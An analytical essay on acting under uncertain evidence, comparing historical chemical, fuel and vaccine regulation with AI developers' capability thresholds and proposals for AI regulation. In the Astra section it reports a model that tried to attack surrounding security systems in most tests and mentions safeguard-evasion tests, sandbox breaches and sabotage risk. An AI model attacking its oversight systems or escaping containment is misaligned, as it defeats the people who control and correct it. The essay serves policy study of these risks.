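Regulators of fuels, chemicals and medicines have often had to act on evidence as incomplete as the evidence about AI. Later research sometimes showed whether the causal link they suspected was real, so their decisions can be studied as individual cases. These cases are too few and too famous to show how often a standard of proof works. A good outcome also doesn't prove that a decision was sensible. A developer who acts whenever a link is at least 5% likely will act needlessly in about 19 out of 20 cases where the link is only 5% likely.

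### Asbestos and the price of waiting

British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A government study in 1930 showed that it scarred their lungs, and Britain brought in dust controls the next year. Researchers linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, an otherwise rare cancer, in 1960. Britain did not complete its ban until 1999. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives asbestos as an example of a danger that regulators disregarded, for lack of scientific proof, until it was too late to prevent severe damage.

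The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) reports a Dutch estimate that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, there would have been about 34,000 fewer victims and €19 billion less spent on clean-up and compensation. In 1965, the link to mesothelioma was plausible but unproven. Even if officials had thought it only 10% likely, the expected benefit of a ban would have been 3,400 fewer victims and €1.9 billion saved.

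Officials in 1965 did not have those loss figures. Asbestos also shows that proof of a causal link does not guarantee strong action. The damage to workers' lungs was well established by 1930, and governments responded with dust limits that left most of the industry alone.

### Three courts on how much evidence is enough

Leaded petrol shows what a regulator can do with a more permissive standard. By the early 1970s lead was known to be poisonous in large doses, but people took it in from food, paint and water as well as exhaust fumes, and nobody could say how much harm the petrol did. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in stages, under a law that let it restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, argued that this wording required proof of actual harm.

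A federal appeals court rejected the argument by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The majority wrote that "we will not demand rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" where the evidence is at the frontier of science. The judges also defined danger by both probability and severity, so a small risk of great harm could count as much as a large risk of small harm, which is close to the expected-loss rule. Over the next four years, Americans' average blood lead fell by about 37% as the use of lead in petrol declined. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that petrol had been a larger source of lead than the industry claimed.

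The US Supreme Court required more of a regulator in its 1980 benzene decision. Benzene was known to cause leukaemia in workers who breathed far more of it than the legal limit of 10 parts per million. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the limit to 1 part per million, reasoning that no level of a carcinogen is known to be safe. The Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the justices, held that the agency first had to find a "significant risk" at the existing limit. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour significant.

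Stevens asked the agency to estimate the size of the risk. He did not require scientific certainty, and he allowed cautious assumptions. The agency then estimated that a working lifetime at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, 95 times the Court's example. It brought back the lower limit in 1987. A study published two years later estimated that exposure above that limit between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths. Requiring an estimate was reasonable, but leaving the old limit in force for seven years while the agency produced one added to those deaths.

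*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. It is closely related to drugs used in hospitals, and officials feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people. The Council of the European Union withdrew approval for the drug's use in feed in 1998, although the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern. Pfizer sued and lost. The court held that the EU may act before a risk is proven, but only on a scientific assessment backed by some evidence, not on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk".

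Denmark had banned the drug in January 1998. Among samples of one common gut bacterium from Danish chickens, the share resistant to the drug fell from 66% in 1997 to 34% in 2000. This is good evidence for the first link, from use on farms to resistance in animals, but it shows very little about the last link, how many patients would have caught an untreatable infection.

These standards can be applied to the earlier trial of the biology model, in which four of 20 novices succeeded. The second analyst thought there was a 30% chance that the link was real, and a real link carried a 5% probability of catastrophe.

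| Standard | Could a regulator require safeguards after this trial? |
|---|---|
| Proof of harm | No, because the result is not statistically significant |
| *Ethyl* | Yes, because a modest probability of a very great harm counts as a danger |
| Benzene | Probably, if the regulator publishes its estimate: 30% of 5% is a 1.5% chance of catastrophe |
| *Pfizer* | Yes, because a trial is scientific evidence; an imagined scenario alone would not be enough |

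The benzene entry is only "probably" because the Court's one-in-a-thousand figure was the risk to each exposed person, and no court has said how likely a catastrophe for a whole society must be to count as a significant risk.

### A vaccine for a pandemic that never came

In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. It resembled the virus that experts then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. The head of the US Centers for Disease Control wrote to his superiors of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the following winter, without giving a probability. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the entire population, and more than 40 million people were vaccinated that autumn. The virus never spread beyond the base. The government stopped the programme in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a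 sometimes fatal paralysis. There was roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 in total.

The precaution proved unnecessary, but this alone does not make it a mistake. If a pandemic had been 10% likely and would have killed 100,000 people, the expected toll was 10,000 deaths, far more than the vaccine's harm. The better criticism is that officials treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision. They could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus appeared somewhere else, as some experts suggested at the time. Storage would have risked a slower response, and whether that risk was worth taking depended on the probability of a pandemic, which the memo left out. A "strong possibility" was enough to justify making the vaccine but too vague to determine whether to start injecting it.

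Nuclear power is a more disputed example. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* recalls that opponents in the early 1990s thought no benefit could justify the possible harm from an accident. It cites a count of 409 reactors opened in the 32 years before the Chernobyl accident and 194 connected in the three decades after it. Given what is now known about climate change, the OECD thinks it fair to ask whether the precautionary choice would have been to build more. Cost and slower growth in demand also played a part, so the count does not show how many reactors precaution prevented. But considering only the dangers of building reactors left out the dangers of the coal plants that ran instead.

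### A regulator that reports its doubt

The courts decided how much evidence a regulator needs before it may act. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in food but does not make the rules, has worked on the step before that. Its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) requires its scientists to say in every assessment what they are unsure of and how much it matters. For a full analysis, the main steps are:

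1. Define the question so precisely that it has a true answer.
2. List the sources of uncertainty in the evidence and in the methods.
3. Express the important ones as probabilities or ranges, using expert judgement where data are missing.
4. Combine them into one statement about the conclusion.
5. Describe separately any doubts that nobody could quantify.

The guidance also defines terms for probability. "Likely" means 66% to 90%, and "very unlikely" means 5% to 10%. It leaves the officials who make the decision to judge how much certainty is enough.

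EFSA used this method in its 2023 opinion on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics and can linings. The most sensitive effect its scientists relied on was a change in the immune cells of mice, which corresponded to a human dose of 8.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight a day. They estimated a 57% to 73% probability that some other effect might begin at a lower dose, so they doubled the usual safety margin from 25 to 50. Dividing 8.2 by 50 gave a new safe daily intake of about 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram, 20,000 times lower than the one EFSA had set in 2015. Most people's exposure was far above the new limit. In December 2024, the European Commission adopted a ban on the chemical in food packaging.

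Readers can see where the doubt entered and what it changed. Someone who finds the extra factor of two arbitrary can remove it and get 0.3 instead of 0.2, and exposure would still be much too high. The largest disagreement was over whether the change in mouse cells mattered for human health. Germany's risk assessment institute doubted that it did, and set a safe intake 1,000 times higher than EFSA's. The range of 57% to 73% does not cover this dispute, because assessors can report only the doubts they share. A range that leaves out the most important doubt can look more reassuring than it should.

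Some philosophers have proposed that regulators should give extra weight to evidence of danger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that this would distort people's beliefs over time. EFSA's guidance has the advantage of leaving the probability estimate unweighted and making any precaution a separate, visible step.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

AI developers have made similar decisions since 2025, mostly under rules they wrote themselves. Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold or, as Anthropic explained, if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" one. Anthropic introduced this rule-out standard in October 2024, when it replaced a list of tests fixed in advance with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough below the threshold.

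The rule took effect with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 clearly outperformed the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some substitute tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it "could not rule out the need" for stronger protection, so it added filters that block certain questions about biological weapons and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, did not come close to the threshold.

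The protections imposed a modest burden. Anthropic expected some false alarms and a moderate increase in computing costs, and it could exempt vetted users from some of the filters. It also reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed the model didn't need them. A low threshold for action is therefore reasonable, as in the example with safeguards that impose little burden.

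Two months later, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as "High" for biological and chemical risk. Its threshold was whether the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" of this. The results were mixed:

- On questions about fixing virology experiments, the model did no better than its predecessors, but all of them beat the average human score of 40%.
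- On open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median scientist.
- On ten very hard biology questions, it answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3.
- Seven experts saw most potential for people who already had laboratory experience, and thought that the model's errors could set back a semi-experienced person by months.

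The third result is weaker evidence than it looks. If the new model had been no better than o3 and all ten questions were equally hard, it would have had about a 5% chance of answering four or more correctly. The testers had also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which makes almost any other model look good by comparison.

OpenAI's main argument was that recent improvements each looked minor but could together push a model over the threshold. This argument did not depend on any single test, and it is a sensible answer to the problem Vredenburgh raised about assessing one system at a time. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to create severe biological harm, but thought it would have been deeply irresponsible to release it without the safeguards. OpenAI later gave the same reason, in nearly the same words, for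 treating GPT-5 as "High".

No later evidence has shown whether either precaution was necessary, and the models are now so out of date that nobody is likely to find out.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "reached"

In cybersecurity, the doubt lasted less than a month. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, the highest level on its scale. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release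 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still referred to "preliminary evidence" on 18 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account.

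OpenAI could settle the question quickly because of how it had worded the threshold. A working attack on a real browser demonstrates the ability directly, whereas proving that a model helps novices in a laboratory takes a long trial with human participants. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend only on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model would enable. Astra's results would not settle how much extra harm to expect, because they leave out who would use the model and what attackers could do without it.

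Even under OpenAI's wording, the verdict of "reached" required some judgement. The first condition refers to "many" critical systems, but the expert tests that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to infer from this sample that the model could break into others. That inference is reasonable, but OpenAI published no probability with its verdict.

On the same day, OpenAI also concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In tests with requests designed to get around those safeguards, the model itself refused 91.5%, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure should be lower because OpenAI has further layers of protection, including filters and account monitoring, but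 readers can't tell from the word "sufficiently" how much lower.

OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests that imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face breach, and Astra tried to in none. This is strong evidence that Astra attempts such attacks less often, but not that it never would.

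OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far, partly because it stayed within its authorised scope. But the company held back some of the larger training runs for future versions until it had set stricter safety and security requirements, and restarted one large run on 28 August. Holding them back was reasonable, because a version with further training may behave differently from the one that passed the tests.

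### Why ruling out danger is still a yes-or-no test

A rule-out standard changes what happens when the evidence is unclear, but it still has only two results. Suppose a developer must add safeguards unless it is at least 95% sure that a model is below the threshold. The table compares this rule with the best decision at two safeguard costs from the earlier example, 2 and 20.

| Probability that the link is real | Rule-out standard | Best decision if safeguards cost 2 | Best decision if safeguards cost 20 |
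|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Cleared | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| 10% | Not cleared | Safeguards | No safeguards |
| 60% | Not cleared | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The rule always gives the right answer when safeguards are cheap, but when they are expensive it goes wrong at 10%, where the developer would pay 20 to reduce its expected loss by 4. It also gives the same result for 10% and 60%, so a government or rival company that is told only "not ruled out" has no figure to compare with its own threshold.

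As models improve, the rule becomes harder to satisfy. Suppose a dangerous model passes a written biology exam 99% of the time, and a harmless but knowledgeable one passes 95% of the time. A pass then raises a 30% probability of danger only to 31%. If every new model passes, none can be cleared, and the rule requires more safeguards each time. That is acceptable while safeguards are cheap. When the next level of safeguards is very expensive or does not exist yet, the developer has to stop, pay for them or change the rule.

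A developer that also judges the evidence has a fourth option, which is to interpret it generously. Reversing the burden of proof is supposed to give companies a reason to produce good evidence, but this works only if someone else decides whether the evidence is good enough.

### Anthropic's policy revision

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, which it had defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. But it warned that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would have liked. Two weeks later it published a completely rewritten policy.

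Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic had supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. The second reason was a political climate opposed to regulation. The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. Anthropic's example was security against the most capable states, which a report by the research organisation RAND described as "currently not possible".

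Some of the record suggests that safeguards tighten as danger becomes harder to rule out. Anthropic kept the protections it had introduced for Opus 4 and promised to maintain or improve them whatever its competitors do. It also promised to extend them to more kinds of use for models that might help experts create new biological weapons. When it became hard to rule out that a model had reached the research threshold, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The new policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

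Other changes support the view that the company rewrites the standard instead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) turns the most demanding requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The company now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or all its competitors have strong safety measures.

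By 24 February, Anthropic had also dropped the threshold it had found so hard to rule out on 10 February. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research centre GovAI, that Anthropic replaced it with a single, much higher one, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Under the old policy, if a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It no longer promises to do so, though its Risk Reports may cover some of the same ground.

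Anthropic had made smaller changes before. In the month it released Opus 4, it narrowed its new security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* complained at the time that the company had promised in 2023 to define the fourth safety level before reaching the third, and had not publicly done so. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the version of the policy containing that promise.

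Both readings are therefore right, but about different safeguards. Anthropic tightened the safeguards it could afford and rewrote the rules for the rest. The threshold formula can show whether rewriting them was justified. If the cost of safeguards rises from 2 to 20 and nothing else changes, the threshold for action rises from 5% to 50%, which supports the company's decision. But the more dangerous models also threaten greater losses. If the loss also grows tenfold, the threshold stays at 5%, and the higher cost does not justify relaxing the rules.

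Anthropic's stronger argument is that if it stopped while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace. In the formula, this competition lowers e, the share of the risk that a safeguard removes. Suppose nine in ten of the attackers whom the safeguards would have stopped use another company's model with equal success. Then e falls from 80% to 8%, and safeguards that cost only 2 are not worth adding unless the link is at least 50% likely. As with models A and B earlier, the low figure is right for the company but wrong for a regulator that can restrict every model. The company also has an interest in believing the low figure, because every developer can use the same argument to excuse itself.

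Outsiders were divided. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, mostly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They became more positive on a closer look, mainly because they think the Risk Reports and a new public list of safety goals make the company more transparent. They were also less worried than others about the dropped commitment, partly because the old policy already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. They also accept that the old rule discouraged honesty, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to stop, and they prefer an open admission to a promise nobody expects the company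 to keep.

The new policy describes risk better than the old one did but does less to force a response. Under the old policy, an unclear result led automatically to stronger safeguards or, in principle, to a pause. Under the new one, Anthropic could publish a Risk Report concluding that the danger is high and release the model anyway, provided it explained why. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would alarm the public as much as a pause would. Anthropic has since allowed the trust that helps oversee it to request outside reviews of these reports, and has stated more clearly that it remains free to pause. Neither change sets a level of risk at which Anthropic must pause.

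## What AI regulation would change

The laws that now cover advanced AI do not set such a level either. The European Union, California and New York require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but largely let each developer decide how much risk is too much.

### What the current rules ask for

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission released in July 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

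The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code. A developer chooses and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, including risk tiers, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. Before release, it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

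The code accounts for uncertainty in several ways. Developers must estimate when their models will reach the next tier and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. They must use state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can "conclusively" rule the risk out. The code also endorses the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and provides for a safety margin. But the process still ends with a decision that the risk is either acceptable or unacceptable.

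California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without human supervision, or escaping human control.

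"Materially contribute" is a weaker test than the simple counterfactual one. In the earlier example of pre-emption, Model A made no difference but may still have contributed. The law also excludes information that is publicly available from sources other than foundation models, the broad type of model that the law covers. A developer therefore cannot excuse its model on the grounds that a rival's model provides the same information. This is sensible for a state that can regulate both. However, the words "single incident" exclude most accumulative harm.

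Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds and apply safeguards, and they must follow it. With each new model they publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. These provisions do not require a probability or a range, so "not established" could be an adequate summary.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments brought it closer to California's law. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that both states require developers to have frameworks explaining how they approach catastrophic-risk thresholds. New York also lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act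 for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Rule | Must developers report doubt about causation? | Does the doubt change their duties? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | In part: they must explain the uncertainties in some forecasts | Yes, through a safety margin, but they choose the criteria |
| California's SB 53 | Not explicitly | Only if their own framework says so |
| New York's RAISE Act | It follows California's approach, though the new office may add rules | Mainly through their own framework |

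A developer's framework therefore matters a great deal, but most are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. All 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions.

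### One trial under three rules

Suppose a law requires safeguards for any model that at least doubles novices' success at dangerous laboratory work. The laboratory trial described earlier estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Whether the developer needs safeguards depends on how the law treats that interval. The last two columns show how often each rule would give the wrong answer in trials of the same precision.

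| Safeguards required if | Result for this trial | Safeguards for a model with no effect | No safeguards for a model that doubles success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect is statistically significant (lower limit above 1) | Release | 2.5% | 43% |
| The central estimate is at least 2 | Release | 2% | 50% |
| The upper limit is at least 2 | Safeguards | 43% | 2.5% |

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers check whether either the mean or the upper end of the confidence interval is below the threshold, depending on the study's design.

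The choice of rule sets how likely a doubling must be before safeguards are required. The trial's interval comes from a Bayesian model, which gives a 2.5% probability that the true value is above the upper limit. The upper-limit rule therefore requires safeguards if a doubling is more than 2.5% likely, and the central-estimate rule requires them if it is more than 50% likely. The trial's estimate of this probability is about 14%.

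A regulator can avoid both extremes by choosing the percentile that fits the cost of the safeguards. If its threshold for action is 5%, it should look at the 95th percentile of the estimate, which is about 2.4, and require safeguards. If the safeguards are more expensive and the threshold is 25%, it should look at the 75th percentile, which is about 1.8, and permit release.

Raman and colleagues add that if the interval overlaps the threshold, researchers should collect a larger sample. To bring the upper limit below 2 with the same central estimate, the trial would have needed roughly 520 people instead of 153. They do not say what should happen to the model in the meantime, though that may matter more than the final result.

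They also recommend a margin of safety, especially for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw those models later. For these models, they suggest setting a capability threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. Such a margin is easy to apply, but combining it with an upper-limit rule requires care because both allow for some of the same uncertainty.

### Reporting what a study could have missed

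No regulator can work out a percentile from a bare verdict. The first change would therefore be to require better reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, which they developed with 23 experts. Among other things, a developer would state:

- the uncertainty in each result and the number of test runs
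- which results would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent
- what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, and whether it said so before the test
- any notable disagreements about what the results mean

The last item would help with the problem in the bisphenol A assessment, where a carefully calculated range left out the largest scientific dispute. Because some details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving those to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that body.

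STREAM covers how well tests are reported, not how good the tests are, and it focuses on automated tests rather than trials with people. Its summary checklist does not mention statistical power. For trials with people, a regulator should add a line to the checklist for the smallest effect that the study had an 80% chance of detecting. In the laboratory trial, that effect was more than a tripling of the rate at which people completed all the core tasks.

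This change would take little effort, and existing law allows it. Developers could use the format in the summaries California already requires, and New York's new office could consider it when making rules.

### From expected harm to a capability limit

The limit in the example, a doubling of success, was arbitrary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains how to derive such a limit from a risk threshold, which sets how likely and how severe a harm is allowed to be. Other industries use risk thresholds. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, an annual risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

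Suppose a regulator accepts an added expected harm of $1 billion a year from novices who misuse a model. An attack would cost $1 trillion, so the model may raise the annual probability of one by at most 0.1 percentage points. Without AI, the probability of an attack by a novice is 0.2% a year, and that probability rises in proportion to novices' success rate. The regulator can therefore allow a model that raises their success rate to at most 1.5 times the rate without AI. If the model doubled their success rate, it would add $2 billion a year in expected harm, twice what the regulator accepts.

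The limit depends heavily on the risk model. If novices account for only a quarter of the 0.2%, the limit rises from 1.5 to 3 times the rate. Based on the laboratory trial, the probability of exceeding the lower limit is 43%, but the probability of exceeding the higher one is only 1%. A regulator with a 5% threshold for action would therefore require safeguards under the lower limit but not under the higher one.

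Because risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think risk thresholds should play a more direct role if the estimates improve. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* has since tried using risk thresholds directly for cyberattacks, and the results varied widely with the assumptions, so the advice still seems right. Even a rough calculation is useful, though, because the developer then has to explain why its limit is two instead of 1.5 or three.

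Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define acceptable risk. None of the current rules described above defines it numerically. California's $1 billion figure is the size of an incident, not an amount of expected harm, and the law doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material".

### Measures that grow with the probability

The regulator could publish a schedule of safeguards that take effect at different probabilities, rather than requiring them all at a single one. The hypothetical schedule below uses the earlier figures, in which the expected loss is $50 billion if the link is real and nobody acts.

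| Measure | Cost ($ billion) | Risk removed | Best if the probability of the link is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | below 2% |
| Account monitoring | 0.2 | 20% | 2% to 6% |
| Monitoring and question filters | 2 | 80% | 6% to 40% |
| Access for vetted users only | 4 | 90% | above 40% |

Each boundary is the extra cost of the next measure divided by the extra loss it prevents. Moving from monitoring to filters costs another 1.8 and prevents another 30 (60% of the 50), so it is worthwhile above 1.8/30, or 6%. The 14% from the laboratory trial is above this boundary, so filters would be worthwhile.

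The ladder lowers the expected loss by $0.2 billion at a probability of 4% and by $1 billion at 60%, compared with a single rule that requires filters when the probability is above 5%. These savings are modest because filters are cheap and effective. A ladder is more valuable where the only alternatives are to do nothing or to ban the model.

The EU code already uses tiers, and California's law allows them, but mainly to separate models by how capable they are. A regulator would add a second scale for how likely a model is to have a given capability. Independent evaluators should estimate that probability, since the developer pays more each time the estimate moves up a level.

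### When to wait, and what to study

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) asks when a regulator should postpone its verdict on a technology. He compares the expected loss from wrongly blocking the technology with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. If the ratio of the first to the second is very low, the regulator should restrict the technology at once. If the ratio is very high, the regulator should permit the technology at once. Ratios in between fall in a "wait-and-monitor" zone.

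In the running example, a false alarm has a loss of 2 and a miss has a loss of 38. At a 14% probability that the model is dangerous, the ratio of expected loss from a false alarm to expected loss from a miss is (0.86 × 2)/(0.14 × 38), or 0.32. If no study could tell safe models from dangerous ones, the regulator should restrict whenever this ratio is below 1, which is equivalent to a probability of danger above 5%. If the regulator could run the earlier hypothetical trial, whose measurement averages 0 for a harmless model and 2 for a dangerous one, the best rule would clear a harmless model 67% of the time, so the trial would be useful. If the loss from a miss were so large that the ratio fell to 0.0001, the same trial would clear a harmless model only about 0.02% of the time, and there would be no point in waiting for the result.

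Regulators can postpone the verdict and still restrict the model. A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under supervision, for a limited time and with a limited number of users, so a mistake does less damage. If a sandbox admitted 1% of the usual users and the risk fell in proportion, the expected loss at 14% would fall from $7 billion to $70 million.

That proportion is doubtful for catastrophic risks. One attacker among the approved users may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and a model that can escape human control can cause one without any users. The breach of Hugging Face began inside a test that was supposed to be isolated. Sandboxes are therefore better suited to testing safeguards against misuse than to testing whether a model would escape.

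The regulator should also decide which study to fund, because the most obvious one may not be the most useful. Suppose the link has a 14% chance of being real, and one study could settle whether it is. Another could settle whether a real link gives a 0.5% or a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. These two values are equally likely and average the usual 5%. Without either study, the best choice is filters, with an expected loss of $3.4 billion. The first study would lower that loss by about $1.7 billion and the second by about $0.7 billion. Both are worth far more than a laboratory trial costs, but most of the benefit goes to the public, so a company has too little reason to pay. Regulators could charge all large developers a fee and let an independent body choose the study.

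New evidence should then reopen the decision. The EU code already provides for lighter tests at set points, such as after a certain amount of training or when there is a change in who can use the model. California requires developers to review their frameworks every year. A regulator could go further and give each risk estimate an expiry date, after which the developer must renew it or move one step up the ladder. Developers should also be able to remove safeguards when better evidence shows they are unnecessary.

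### Licences that unsafe developers would not buy

All of these changes rely on information from companies that know more about their models than the regulator does. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a licensing system that uses that knowledge. A developer pays a fee for a licence, and test results determine how much it may earn. The regulator designs the licences so that a developer whose system breaks the rules cannot expect to earn back the fee, while a developer that complies can expect a profit. Developers who know their systems would fail then have no reason to apply.

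The central theorem gives two conditions for this to be possible. The regulator must describe the prohibited systems by the probabilities of their test results, and those probability distributions must form a credal set, a concept from the theory of imprecise probability. A credal set is closed, meaning it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning any random mixture of prohibited distributions is also prohibited.

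Suppose a rule requires a system to refuse at least 90% of dangerous chemistry requests and at least 90% of dangerous biology requests. One model refuses 100% of the chemistry requests and 84% of the biology requests, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A company that sends each request to one of them at random refuses 92% of both kinds and passes, without having improved either model. The regulator could prohibit all such mixtures, but this would also exclude some honest developers. It could instead require an average of 95% across the two subjects. Both models and the mixture average 92%, so all three would fail.

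The licences are closely related to hypothesis tests. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, the fee is 15 and the most a developer can earn is 250. If a prohibited system passes at most 6% of the time, its developer earns at most 15 on average and so gains nothing by applying. The highest permitted error rate is therefore the fee divided by the maximum earnings. If a company could earn $40 billion from a model and the fee were $10 million, the error rate could be at most 0.025%. Under a conventional 5% test, a company with a dangerous model would have expected earnings of $2 billion.

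Singh and colleagues also use testing by betting, in which the value of the licence changes as results arrive. Suppose a system must refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests. The licence starts at the fee of 15, rises by 5% with each refusal and falls by 45% with each failure. For a system that refuses exactly 90%, the average change is zero. One failure in 100 requests would multiply the value by about 69, so the licence reaches its cap of 250. With ten failures, the licence is worth about 3. The developer chooses how much to stake on each result and will stake more if it is confident in its system.

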